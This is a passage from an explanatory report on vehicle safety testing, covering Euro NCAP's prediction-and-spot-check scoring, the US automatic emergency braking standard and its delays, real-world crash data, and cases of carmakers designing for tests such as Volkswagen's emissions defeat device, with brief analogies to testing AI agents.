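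Euro NCAP does not make entirely clear what counts as doing worse than predicted. In one place it defines failure as any drop from the predicted colour. In its table of test conditions, however, it accepts any colour except red when a change makes the test harder, such as a faster pedestrian. It requires the full predicted performance only for other changes. The second rule seems fairer, because a car has less time to brake for a faster pedestrian, so even a very good system may hit the pedestrian at a slightly higher speed.

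Euro NCAP is still adjusting these rules. In the October 2025 version (Euro NCAP, 2025), targets turned by up to 20 degrees in either direction. The current version has smaller or one-sided turns in every scenario that uses this layer, and it no longer requires cars to detect a pedestrian who walks at only 3 km/h.

### A worked example

The scenario in which a cyclist rides out from behind an obstruction on the kerb side is worth 2.5 points: 2.0 for the Standard Range, 0.25 for the Extended Range and 0.25 for robustness. Its grid has 30 cells, one for each combination of six car speeds and five impact points. The split and colours in this example are invented: the 18 cells at the three central impact points are Standard, the other 12 are Extended, and the maker predicts these colours for the Standard cells.

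| Car speed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | green | green | green |
| 20 km/h | green | green | green |
| 30 km/h | green | green | green |
| 40 km/h | yellow | green | green |
| 50 km/h | orange | yellow | green |
| 60 km/h | red | orange | yellow |

The results are worst at 25% because the cyclist has only just entered the car's path, which leaves the car less time to react.

There are 12 green cells, three yellow, two orange and one red, and their values add up to 12 + 2.25 + 1 + 0 = 15.25. The Standard score is this total divided by the number of cells and multiplied by the points available: 15.25 / 18 × 2.0 = 1.69.

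In the Extended Range, every colour except red counts as a full success. If the maker predicts red for two of the 12 cells, it has claimed 83% of the range. Euro NCAP rounds this down to the nearest of three steps, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the maker gets 75% of 0.25 points, or 0.19.

Ten robustness layers apply to this scenario, and each is worth a tenth of the 0.25 points. A car can earn these points only if it has earned at least half the Standard points, as this one has. The maker claims five layers, so it predicts 0.13 points. The predicted total is 2.01 out of 2.5.

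The laboratory then runs its checks. Euro NCAP has drawn the layer with a faster cyclist, and in the first Standard check the car hits the dummy hard enough to score red, so the layer fails. The laboratory repeats the test at the normal cycling speed, and the car passes. It also passes the second check. In the third, it hits the dummy faster than predicted and also fails one of the two extra runs that the maker pays for, so it passes two of the three Standard checks. In the Extended Range, it passes one check out of two.

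| | Predicted | After checks, simulated | After checks, asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Range | 1.69 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Extended Range | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Robustness layers | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.01 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The robustness row is calculated as if a failed layer drops out of the count, leaving four. Most of the loss comes from a single failed Standard check, which lowered the score by 0.56 points, while the failed layer lowered it by 0.025. If another Standard check had failed, the maker would have kept 0.56 Standard points with simulation and none without it.

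### Does exaggerating pay?

Suppose a fifth of the cells a maker has claimed are false, meaning the car would fail if tested on them. Each random check then has an 80% chance of landing on a true cell, so the maker has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of passing three checks. The chance is slightly lower in a small grid because the laboratory doesn't draw the same cell twice. With four false cells out of 20, it is 49%.

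Three checks are therefore weak evidence about any one scenario. But a maker that exaggerates this much in every scenario has only about a 26% chance of passing every check over two scenarios, 3.5% over five and 0.1% over ten. After all 27, Euro NCAP would almost certainly know that the predictions were unreliable, even if it couldn't tell which untested cells were false.

These figures assume that the car always fails a false cell. If the false cells are borderline ones, which the car passes half the time, the extra runs raise the maker's chance of getting through three checks from 51% to 79%.

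The maker presumably cares more about its score than about a clean record, so the average result is the better test of the rules. If a car avoids the collision in 80% of the Standard cells and deserves red in the rest, an honest maker predicts exactly that and scores 80%. A maker that predicts green everywhere also averages 80% if Euro NCAP accepts its simulation, so it gains nothing. If it only asserts the colours, it passes all three checks 51% of the time and keeps its full score, passes two of them 38% of the time and keeps two thirds, and otherwise gets nothing. Its average is then 77%, or 66% with five checks.

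Exaggerating slightly is even worse for a maker. If the false cells are really yellow, an honest maker would score 95%, but one that calls them green averages 80% or 77%, because the penalty for a failed check is the same whether the prediction was wrong by one colour or by four. A maker that isn't sure about a cell has reason to choose the lower colour, particularly as a car that beats its prediction still passes. In principle, the published scores should therefore be slightly cautious.

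This design needs few tests, but it depends on the maker and Euro NCAP agreeing in advance on a complete list of cells and on what counts as success in each. An AI developer could make predictions in the same way, but someone would first have to write such a list for AI agents.

### Limits that Euro NCAP admits

The spot checks work less well for robustness. Perception layers make up 60% to 86% of the layers that apply in each frontal scenario. Since all the layers in a scenario are worth the same, most of the robustness points depend on data that makers collect and select. Palao and colleagues concede that the programme is "not fully independent" in this respect. They call the arrangement transitional and say that Euro NCAP is looking for ways to rely less on makers' data.

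The robustness points are also few. A car with full marks in both ranges and no robustness points would score 54 out of 60. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can get a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, and they expect later versions of the protocol to give robustness more weight. For now, a maker with a limited budget would do better to fix one failing Standard cell than to make its braking work in low sun. In the cyclist example, turning the red cell green would add 0.11 points, more than four times the value of a robustness layer.

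The layers also don't cover every realistic change. Euro NCAP left out some variations it had tried because laboratories couldn't reproduce them reliably, and it tests one layer at a time, so no test combines a faster pedestrian with rain. Some road layouts are missing as well. WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, a set of open simulations based on the previous version of the protocol, adds three scenarios drawn from research on crash videos. In one, the test car turns across the path of an oncoming car hidden behind a larger vehicle, whereas in Euro NCAP's version of that turn the oncoming car is in plain view.

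## How do tests become rules, and how are they kept up to date?

A track test becomes a rule when a regulator writes it into law, and it becomes part of a rating when an organisation such as Euro NCAP decides to score it. A law binds every new car but takes years to change, while a rating can change more often but is voluntary for carmakers. For example, Congress ordered the US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, in 2021, and manufacturers may not have to comply until 2031. Developers of AI agents release new versions every few months, so compulsory tests for agents would have to change much faster.

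### What the US standard requires

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) covers nearly all new cars, vans, SUVs and pickups with a loaded weight of up to 10,000 lb (4,536 kg). In track tests, a car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and with a pedestrian by day and by night. The night tests matter because 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

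In NHTSA's 2023 proposal, most of which the agency adopted, the top speed of 62 mph is less demanding than it looks because it applies only to runs in which a robot also presses the brake pedal, to imitate a driver who brakes too gently. The limit for a car that brakes on its own is 50 mph.

A second requirement goes beyond the track tests. The car must have a system that warns the driver and applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, at any speed from about 6 to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 6 to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA has no performance test for this requirement, and its definition of emergency braking includes systems that only make a collision less severe. So a car that brakes at 90 mph and still hits the vehicle in front could comply.

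The standard also includes two tests for false alarms and requires a light that warns the driver if the system stops working properly. Manufacturers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the braking off, except in some police vehicles.

NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It puts the cost at $354 million a year, or about $23 for each new vehicle if Americans buy 15 to 16 million of them. Most of the cost is for better software. NHTSA assumes that only 5% of vehicles will need extra hardware (a second sensor).

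### From the 2021 statute to the 2026 proposal

Most US cars had some form of automatic braking before any law required it. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would fit it to nearly all their vehicles, and by 2022 about 90% of new light vehicles had it. But the promise set a low standard. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Most deaths happen in crashes at higher speeds than those tested.

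In November 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for automatic braking. NHTSA published a proposal in June 2023, received more than 1,000 comments and issued the standard in May 2024. It had planned to give manufacturers three years to meet most of the requirements and four to meet the rest, but gave them about five years, until 1 September 2029, to meet them all.

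The industry's main trade association and several carmakers petitioned for changes that summer. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) corrected one of the tests and clarified the rules on warning sounds and symbols, but rejected the main requests. The trade association sued on 17 January 2025. Explaining its lawsuit, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) argued that carmakers couldn't meet the standard with widely used braking technology.

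Three days later the incoming Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not taken effect. NHTSA (2025) moved the start date of the November revision from 27 January to 20 March but left the 2029 deadline unchanged. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the government asked the court in February 2025 to pause the case while it reviewed the standard. The court agreed, and the case was still paused in April 2026. On 23 March 2026 the department told the court that it was drafting a proposal to give manufacturers two more years.

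NHTSA announced that proposal on 24 November 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The deadline would move to 1 September 2031, or a year later for small manufacturers. The extension is only a proposal, despite the headline, and is open for public comment for 60 days. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA says the technology has improved less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but the announcement gives no pass rates.

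In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, called the delay unnecessary, partly because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure is weak evidence, since a car can have automatic braking and still fall far short of the new standard. If no car met the standard early, the two-year delay would lead to roughly 720 more deaths by NHTSA's own estimate. The real number should be lower, because NHTSA expected many models to comply before the deadline.

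### What the manufacturers object to

The main dispute is over whether cars can avoid contact every time. The Alliance pointed out that even the best car in NHTSA's 2023 research hit the target on some runs. NHTSA replied that this car had avoided contact in nearly all the tests, had hit the vehicle ahead at only about 5 km/h or less when it failed, and cost less than the average new car, although its makers hadn't designed it to meet the standard. NHTSA also has legal authority to set standards that force manufacturers to develop better technology, so it doesn't have to show that any current car meets every requirement. This is a good answer on whether the standard is achievable, but a less complete one on how soon every model can achieve it. If the model year 2025 results are as poor as NHTSA now suggests, the manufacturers had a point about timing.

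The manufacturers also asked for more than one attempt. Under the standard, NHTSA can repeat a test as often as it likes, and a single contact counts as a failure. One of their suggestions was to require five passes out of seven, much as the US ratings programme does. A car that avoids the target 90% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least five runs out of seven, but only a 48% chance of passing all seven. To have a 90% chance of passing all seven, it would need to avoid the target about 98.5% of the time.

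NHTSA answered that its older braking standard allows repeat runs because human test drivers need several attempts to get the best performance from the brakes, whereas in these tests the car or a robot does the braking. That answer addresses variation between drivers but not variation in what the car's sensors detect. By the Alliance's count, cars failed more than a quarter of NHTSA's pedestrian runs at 10 mph. The Alliance also calculated that a hot track can add 2.5 to 3 m to a car's stopping distance. NHTSA expects manufacturers to build in a safety margin to allow for such variation.

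Drivers would be more likely to notice false alarms. The Alliance's chief executive, John Bozzella, predicted that cars would become "unpredictable, erratic" in a letter to Congress quoted in Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*. To avoid contact at higher speeds, a car has to brake earlier, when it is harder to predict what a pedestrian or the driver ahead will do. If it brakes for a pedestrian who would have stopped anyway, the car behind may run into it.

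NHTSA called this speculative because the manufacturers had supplied no data showing that false alarms would increase. In its own analysis, it assumes that false alarms will stay as common as they are now. That seems optimistic for systems that have to react sooner, but NHTSA puts the standard's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra crashes would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the standard did more harm than good. Even so, NHTSA has reopened the question in its November 2026 proposal, where it requests data on false alarms and on the risks of unexpected braking.

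The two false-alarm tests in the standard cover only a few situations. For everything else, NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and seek recalls, as it already does when cars brake for no reason. The Alliance considers it unfair to punish manufacturers for a side effect of meeting the standard. NHTSA replies, persuasively, that the situations that cause false alarms vary too much for a fixed list of tests, so investigating them case by case makes sense.

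Toyota and Volkswagen suggested a compromise in which a car could still touch the target at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that each year this would lead to 2,192 more minor, 31 more moderate and three more serious injuries among pedestrians, and one more death. It valued the loss at $179 million, or 4.9% of the standard's benefits for pedestrians. NHTSA rejected the compromise because it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed, and because many entire safety rules are worth less than $179 million.

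The Alliance estimated that compliance would add $200 to $4,200 to the cost of each vehicle. NHTSA objected that the higher figure included lidar and a head-up display, which the standard doesn't require. Volkswagen had better evidence for allowing an off switch. Among more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where such switches are legal, only 0.2% had their automatic braking turned off more than ten times. NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers are different. A better reply might have been that drivers could use the switch more often if the new systems intervened more often.

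NHTSA did accept one of the manufacturers' objections, about the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. The standard placed the parked car 1 m from the side of the test car, but small permitted errors in the positions of both cars could reduce the gap to 0.75 m. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car would then have only 0.15 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking, instead of 0.35. NHTSA checked the calculation, agreed that the test was harder than it had intended, and revised the measurements to keep the gap at 1 m or more.

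The Alliance also complained that the standard doesn't limit how far NHTSA may drive a car before testing it. NHTSA set no limit so that manufacturers could not design a braking system that recognises the conditions before a test. If every test began with the same short drive, a system could use that drive to predict that a dummy would appear.

### How often ratings change

Ratings don't have to go through this process, but they can still be slow to change. NHTSA proposed adding pedestrian braking to its ratings programme in March 2022. It has since delayed the programme's new crash-avoidance tests to model year 2027, about 12 years after Euro NCAP first used pedestrian dummies. In May 2026 NHTSA proposed adding rear automatic braking, which stops a reversing car before it hits something.

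Euro NCAP revises its tests on a published three-year cycle. The current tests date from 2026, and the next full revision is due in 2029. Because a new model takes years to develop, manufacturers need to know well in advance what will earn points in the next tests. Later versions will probably give robustness layers more weight, as Palao and colleagues expect. Euro NCAP also corrects details between full revisions.

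A tougher rating test can lead to quick improvements in cars. IIHS introduced one in 2024. When IIHS drove cars toward a stationary target at 43 mph, 10% of 2023 models avoided the target on every run, compared with 56% of 2024 models. Some of the improvement may reflect work already under way. NHTSA used these results as evidence that manufacturers could meet its legal standard.

But 44% of those 2024 models still hit the target at least once, and a rating doesn't force their makers to fix them. Renault could legally keep selling the Zoe, a small electric car, after its Euro NCAP rating fell from five stars in 2013 to zero in 2021. The tests had become harder, and Renault had fitted a less protective side airbag.

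NHTSA gives two reasons for not relying on ratings alone. When electronic stability control and reversing cameras counted only towards its ratings, about 70% of vehicles had them, and the rest got them only when the law required it. NHTSA also doubts that ratings will work as well for pedestrian braking, because pedestrian braking protects someone other than the car's buyer. The second reason also applies to AI agents. A customer choosing a coding agent has more reason to care whether it deletes their company's files than whether it attacks somebody else's server.

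The law is slow partly because NHTSA has limited staff and has to justify each requirement and answer objections in enough detail to defend itself in court. Congress ordered 22 vehicle rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 NHTSA had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The agency had 790 employees at its peak in 2024 and 554 in January 2026.

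It is probably best to use ratings to try out harder tests and the law to bring the slowest manufacturers up to a minimum. The US has done roughly this with automatic braking, but the legal minimum has taken so long that the country has had to rely on the 2016 promise, which set a very low standard.

### When the software changes after the test

A manufacturer can now change how a car brakes, for better or worse, by sending it new software over the internet. In 2018, the American testing organisation Consumer Reports found that a Tesla Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 mph. Tesla sent out an update, and the same car then stopped in 133 feet.

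Under US self-certification, manufacturers don't need approval for later updates either, but the law forbids them from knowingly disabling safety equipment that a federal standard requires. If an update leaves the brakes working but makes them engage for no reason, NHTSA can investigate it as a defect and seek a recall, which the manufacturer may be able to do with another update. FMVSS 127 tests won't reveal such a problem in older cars, because NHTSA intends the tests for cars in as-new condition.

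UN Regulation No. 156, a type-approval rule that applies to new cars in the European Union, requires manufacturers to track which software affects approved systems and to assess each update before releasing it. If an update would change something the authority approved, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority first. The rule relies on manufacturers to recognise which updates require this.

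Ratings organisations have less control. They can retest a car, but neither Euro NCAP nor NHTSA repeats its rating tests for every software release. The star rating applies to the car that the laboratory tested, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the car would get the same rating with its current software.

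## Do good test results hold up on the road?

On US roads, cars with automatic emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it. Much of what the track tests measure therefore carries over to the road, though the reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists is only about 9%. There is also good evidence that carmakers design for the tests. They have sometimes improved only what the test covered, and Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it.

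### Half as many rear-end crashes

The largest US dataset on the question comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their records. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the partnership and analyses the data. The partnership's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) uses equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles of 168 models. MITRE used vehicle identification numbers to match these records to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It found 7.7 million of the carmakers' vehicles in the reports, including 2.1 million in the kinds of crash the study examined.

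Cars that are driven more have more crashes, and the police reports don't give mileage. MITRE instead counted how often cars in each group were hit from behind, as a rough measure of how much the group was driven. A car's own automatic braking should have little effect on that count.

| | With automatic braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 115,248 | 467,649 |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 364,432 | 618,350 |
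| First row divided by second | 0.32 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, so the raw counts suggest a reduction of 58%. Some of that reduction arises because cars with automatic braking tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. After MITRE adjusted for model year, vehicle type, driver's age, alcohol, weather, speed limit and several other factors, the reduction was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

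That interval accounts only for chance, and the method could be wrong in other ways. If automatic braking made cars stop unexpectedly, other drivers would hit them from behind more often. This would raise the count in the second row of the table and make the system look better than it is. PARTS (2025) checked this in a separate report with pooled mileage data and found that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind no more often than other cars. This also counts against the carmakers' warning that false alarms would cause rear-end crashes, at least for the systems of those years, which were less demanding than the ones the new US standard will require.

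Another weakness is that almost every car from 2020 onwards has automatic braking, which leaves few cars without it for comparison. MITRE therefore had to assume that the general improvement it saw in cars from 2015 to 2019 had continued at the same rate. It also knew only whether the factory had fitted the system, not whether the driver had switched it off, which probably makes the estimate too low.

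The carmakers helped to design the study and have an interest in the result, but IIHS, which insurers fund, also puts the reduction at up to half. Because of the carmakers' involvement, PARTS publishes nothing that would identify a manufacturer, so a buyer can't use the study to find out which cars brake well.

Newer systems work better. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), broke the results down by the worst injury in each crash:

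| Crashes | Rear-end | With pedestrians, cyclists and similar |
|---|---|---|
| All (for pedestrians, all with a possible injury or worse) | 49% fewer | 9% fewer |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 42% fewer | 10% fewer |

The reduction is larger for injury crashes than for all rear-end crashes, probably because a car that brakes too late to avoid a collision can still slow down enough to prevent injuries. The reduction is smaller for the worst crashes. PARTS suggests that these more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed for. The data included too few deaths to analyse separately.

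Automatic braking was also less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on wet roads and on bends. The systems therefore work best in conditions like those on the track. This doesn't prove that carmakers neglected other conditions, because tyres grip less on wet roads whatever the software does, and cameras work less well at night.

Automatic braking prevented fewer crashes into motorcycles, buses and large trucks than into cars, although the data included few crashes of those kinds. Tests at the time mostly used a dummy car. The tougher test from IIHS (2024) added a motorcycle and a large truck, and only one of the first ten small SUVs tested earned a good rating.

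### Pedestrians

The 9% figure for pedestrians and cyclists is based on about 17,000 crashes, compared with more than half a million for rear-end crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 3% to 14%. The figure also depends heavily on the adjustments. The raw counts, calculated as in the table above, would give 26%.

Earlier IIHS research, which Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) summarises, found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes but almost no effect on dark roads. PARTS found no difference between day and night in the effect on pedestrian crashes, but it may not have had enough crashes to detect one. The two studies covered different cars and adjusted for different things, so it's hard to say which is closer to the truth for a car sold today.

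Both figures are far below what the same kind of system achieves against rear-end crashes. This is probably partly because pedestrians are harder to detect and predict. A car ahead is a large metal object that usually keeps to its lane, whereas a pedestrian can step off the kerb at any moment. The age of the cars probably matters too. Many of those in the data went on sale when US pedestrian tests were new or didn't exist, so their makers had little reason to tune the systems for darkness, when most US pedestrian deaths happen.

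Test results have shown signs of improvement since then. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, drove four cars at a robotic adult pedestrian at 25 mph for its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). At night the cars avoided the pedestrian in 60% of cases, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. But four cars are too few to represent the whole market, and these are again track results. Crash records will take several more years to show whether the roads have become safer to the same degree.

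### Do cars with better scores do better?

All the figures so far compare cars that have a braking system with cars that don't. But a buyer who reads ratings wants to know whether a car with a good score is safer than a car with a bad one.

PARTS made that comparison for two tests in NHTSA's ratings programme. In one, the driver brakes too gently and the system has to add force. In the other, the car is travelling at 45 mph towards a car doing 20 mph and has to brake by itself. Models that failed either test also did worse on the road, preventing fewer rear-end crashes than average.

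However, models with no test results on file did better than average, which would be surprising if carmakers were hiding bad results. PARTS thinks some of these models had not yet been tested when the carmaker supplied its data. All the scores came from carmakers' own submissions to NHTSA, which repeats only some of the tests. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

In *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (2010), Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared Euro NCAP's crash-test ratings with Swedish records of collisions between two cars. Because both cars go through the same collision, they divided the number of crashes that injured the driver of the rated car by the number that injured the other driver, and compared this ratio between ratings. Five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than two-star cars, a 23% lower risk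 of serious or fatal injury and a 68% lower risk of death (plus or minus 32 percentage points). IIHS has published a similar result for its own frontal test, in which drivers of cars rated good were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

Studies like these have several confounders. In a collision between two cars, people in the heavier car are safer and people in the lighter one are at greater risk, so researchers have to correct for weight. Five-star cars are usually newer and may have better brakes, tyres and belts that the rating didn't measure. People who choose a car for its safety rating may also drive more carefully and wear their seat belts more often. Comparing two cars in the same crash removes some of these problems, because careful driving affects whether a crash happens more than who gets hurt in it. But this method can't separate the effect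 of the test from other improvements made in the same years. Tingvall had also chaired Euro NCAP, which is a possible conflict of interest.

### Stronger on the side that IIHS tested

In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only a quarter of the car's width, at the front corner on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Such a crash largely bypasses the car's main energy-absorbing front structure. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good rating.

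For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches (33 cm) further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches (25 cm), and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

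When the engineers took off the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue were built differently on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used thicker or different metal on the driver's side, which can't be seen by looking at the car.

Some of the difference has innocent causes, since the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals stiffen the driver's side of any car, and two crash tests of the same model never give quite the same result. But when IIHS crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in its older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Other countries run that kind of test on cars with the steering wheel on the right, so a carmaker that sells the same model worldwide has to strengthen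 both sides. Only IIHS ran the narrower test, and only on the driver's side.

Calling this cheating would be unfair, because IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner, and every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014. IIHS now tests both sides and uses the lower of the two results, according to its *Current models*.

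Good ratings for driver protection also didn't guarantee good protection in the back seat. Most models had earned good ratings for years in the older frontal test, which rated protection for the driver. When IIHS began rating protection for a rear passenger as well, only two of the first 15 small SUVs got a good rating and nine got a poor one, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*.

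### Cones, parked cars and reflective strips

Software can be just as narrow, and the gaps are harder to predict. While Euro NCAP was developing its robustness layers, it had laboratories test four vehicles with a longer list of small changes to the test conditions. Palao and colleagues describe these trials, which started from two ordinary tests, one with an adult crossing the road from the far side and one with a stationary car in the lane ahead.

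In the pedestrian test, the laboratories added a speed bump, a parked car, a roadside object, a row of traffic cones, a stopped car facing the other way, and a cyclist who partly hid the pedestrian, one at a time. They also dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still or made it jog on the spot, and gave it a companion. In the other test, they turned the stationary car by 45, 135 or 180 degrees. They made the test car weave gently in both tests, by about 20 or 40 cm in the pedestrian test.

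Most systems handled moderate changes in speed or impact point unless they had very little time to react. Changes to the target's movement, such as its speed, direction or starting position, tended to hurt performance more than changes to the scenery. But some cars that did well in the standard test braked much worse when the scene included traffic cones beside their path, a parked car or a partly hidden pedestrian.

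These results are exploratory and qualitative, as Palao and colleagues say. They grade each change only by whether it affected none, fewer than half, more than half or all of a vehicle's runs. Four vehicles also can't represent a market in which Euro NCAP rated more than 120 in 2025. The trials can't show why a system failed, although the danger to a pedestrian is the same whatever the cause. An engineer may have tuned the system to the published test, or its training data may have included too few cones.

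IIHS found a particularly unfortunate example of the same problem. Its researchers drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing a dark road (Spivey, 2024). They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The strips make a walking person easy for human drivers to recognise because they show the body's movement.

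The CX-5 hit the dummy in 88% of runs and the CR-V in 84%, and neither slowed down for the reflective strips, Automotive Dive reports. The Forester did far better, so the clothing can be detected, and the other two systems could presumably have been made to handle it. A likely explanation is that bright strips break up the outline the software uses to detect pedestrians, though these trials didn't examine the software. In the American Automobile Association's trials, high-visibility clothing helped some cars and made others miss the pedestrian completely. Road workers wear such clothing at night because they expect to be near traffic.

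### Volkswagen's diesel cars

As far as anyone has shown, the cars in these trials could not detect that they were being tested. The clearest example of vehicles that could is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected exhaust emissions tests rather than crash tests.

In a US emissions test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Instruments measure exhaust emissions, including nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The test is highly repeatable, which also makes it easy to recognise, because the speed follows a known schedule and the steering wheel stays still while the wheels turn.

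According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen's engine software detected when a car was being tested from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it switched to a setting that made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed.

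A car can have a legitimate reason to detect that it is on test rollers. If only two of its wheels are turning, its stability control may wrongly register a skid and intervene. Volkswagen's software was illegal because it changed the emissions the test was supposed to measure.

The agency could not have exposed this by repeating the laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work, partly hoping to show Europeans how clean American diesels were. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW generally stayed within the limit on the road,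 so the limit was achievable.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. The state and federal regulators then refused to approve the company's next diesel models until it explained the emissions. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the software was designed to detect tests and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

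A carmaker might be able to do the same with automatic braking, because the track offers plenty of clues, such as a straight approach at constant speed towards two parked cars and a foam child dummy. A car that brakes early does well in tests but annoys drivers on the road, so a manufacturer could gain by making the system brake earlier on the track. However, this trick would be harder to keep up than Volkswagen's, because crash records provide a check outside the laboratory. Automatic braking has halved rear-end crashes, which it would not have done if it worked only for dummies.

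### When designing for the test still saves lives

Designing for a test is a problem only to the extent that the test differs from real crashes. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues from a Swedish test track, two carmakers, two insurers and a traffic measurement company analysed German and Swedish crash records. In 52% to 69% of collisions between cars and pedestrians, depending on the dataset, the car was going straight and the pedestrian was crossing its path, as in Euro NCAP's crossing tests. These collisions accounted for 63% to 82% of the deaths.

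The test speeds also match those in real crashes. In 471 reconstructed German crashes of this kind, the cars averaged 37 km/h two seconds before impact when the pedestrian came from the right, and 44 km/h when the pedestrian came from the left. Both are well inside Euro NCAP's range of 10 to 60 km/h. On average the cars had lost only about 4 or 5 km/h by the time they hit the pedestrian, so the steady speed of the track test is close to what drivers often do in real crashes.

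The test leaves out the surroundings. Petersson and colleagues describe today's rating scenarios as greatly simplified. They studied individual crashes and found bins, bollards, parked cars and low sun, which a clean track lacks. Their findings contributed to Euro NCAP's robustness layers. If the European proportions also hold in the US, and the American systems worked only when a pedestrian crossed straight ahead, a 9% reduction overall would mean that they prevented 13% to 17% of those crashes. Even on that generous reading, most of the crashes that resemble the test still happen, so the missing surroundings, along with darkness and the age of the systems, must matter a great deal.

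The rear-end results show how much a test can achieve when it closely resembles a common crash. Running into a stopped car was the most frequent crash type in the US data from 2004, and it is easy to stage realistically with a dummy car. A carmaker that only tuned its brakes for that test would still prevent many real crashes. Likewise, the cars that were stronger on the driver's side did make their drivers safer, though their passengers got less protection than they might have expected. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, ran cleanly only on the rollers, so nobody outside the laboratory benefited.

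A test result alone can't distinguish these cases, and outside evidence can take weeks or years to gather. A few weeks of driving with portable equipment raised doubts about Volkswagen. PARTS needed eight years of crash data on automatic braking before it could say with any confidence that pedestrian systems worked at all, and by then many of the cars it had studied were several generations out of date.

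## Can a test track show that a driverless car is safe?

A track test can show that a driverless car copes with a particular emergency, but not that the car is safe overall, because an automated driving system (ADS) has to handle everything that happens in its operational design domain. A robotaxi has to merge, give way to ambulances, obey a police officer's hand signals and decide what to do after a collision. Nobody can write a complete list of such situations, so developers and regulators also want to know how often the whole system fails on real roads. Measuring the rate of deaths takes far more driving than a company can do before launch.

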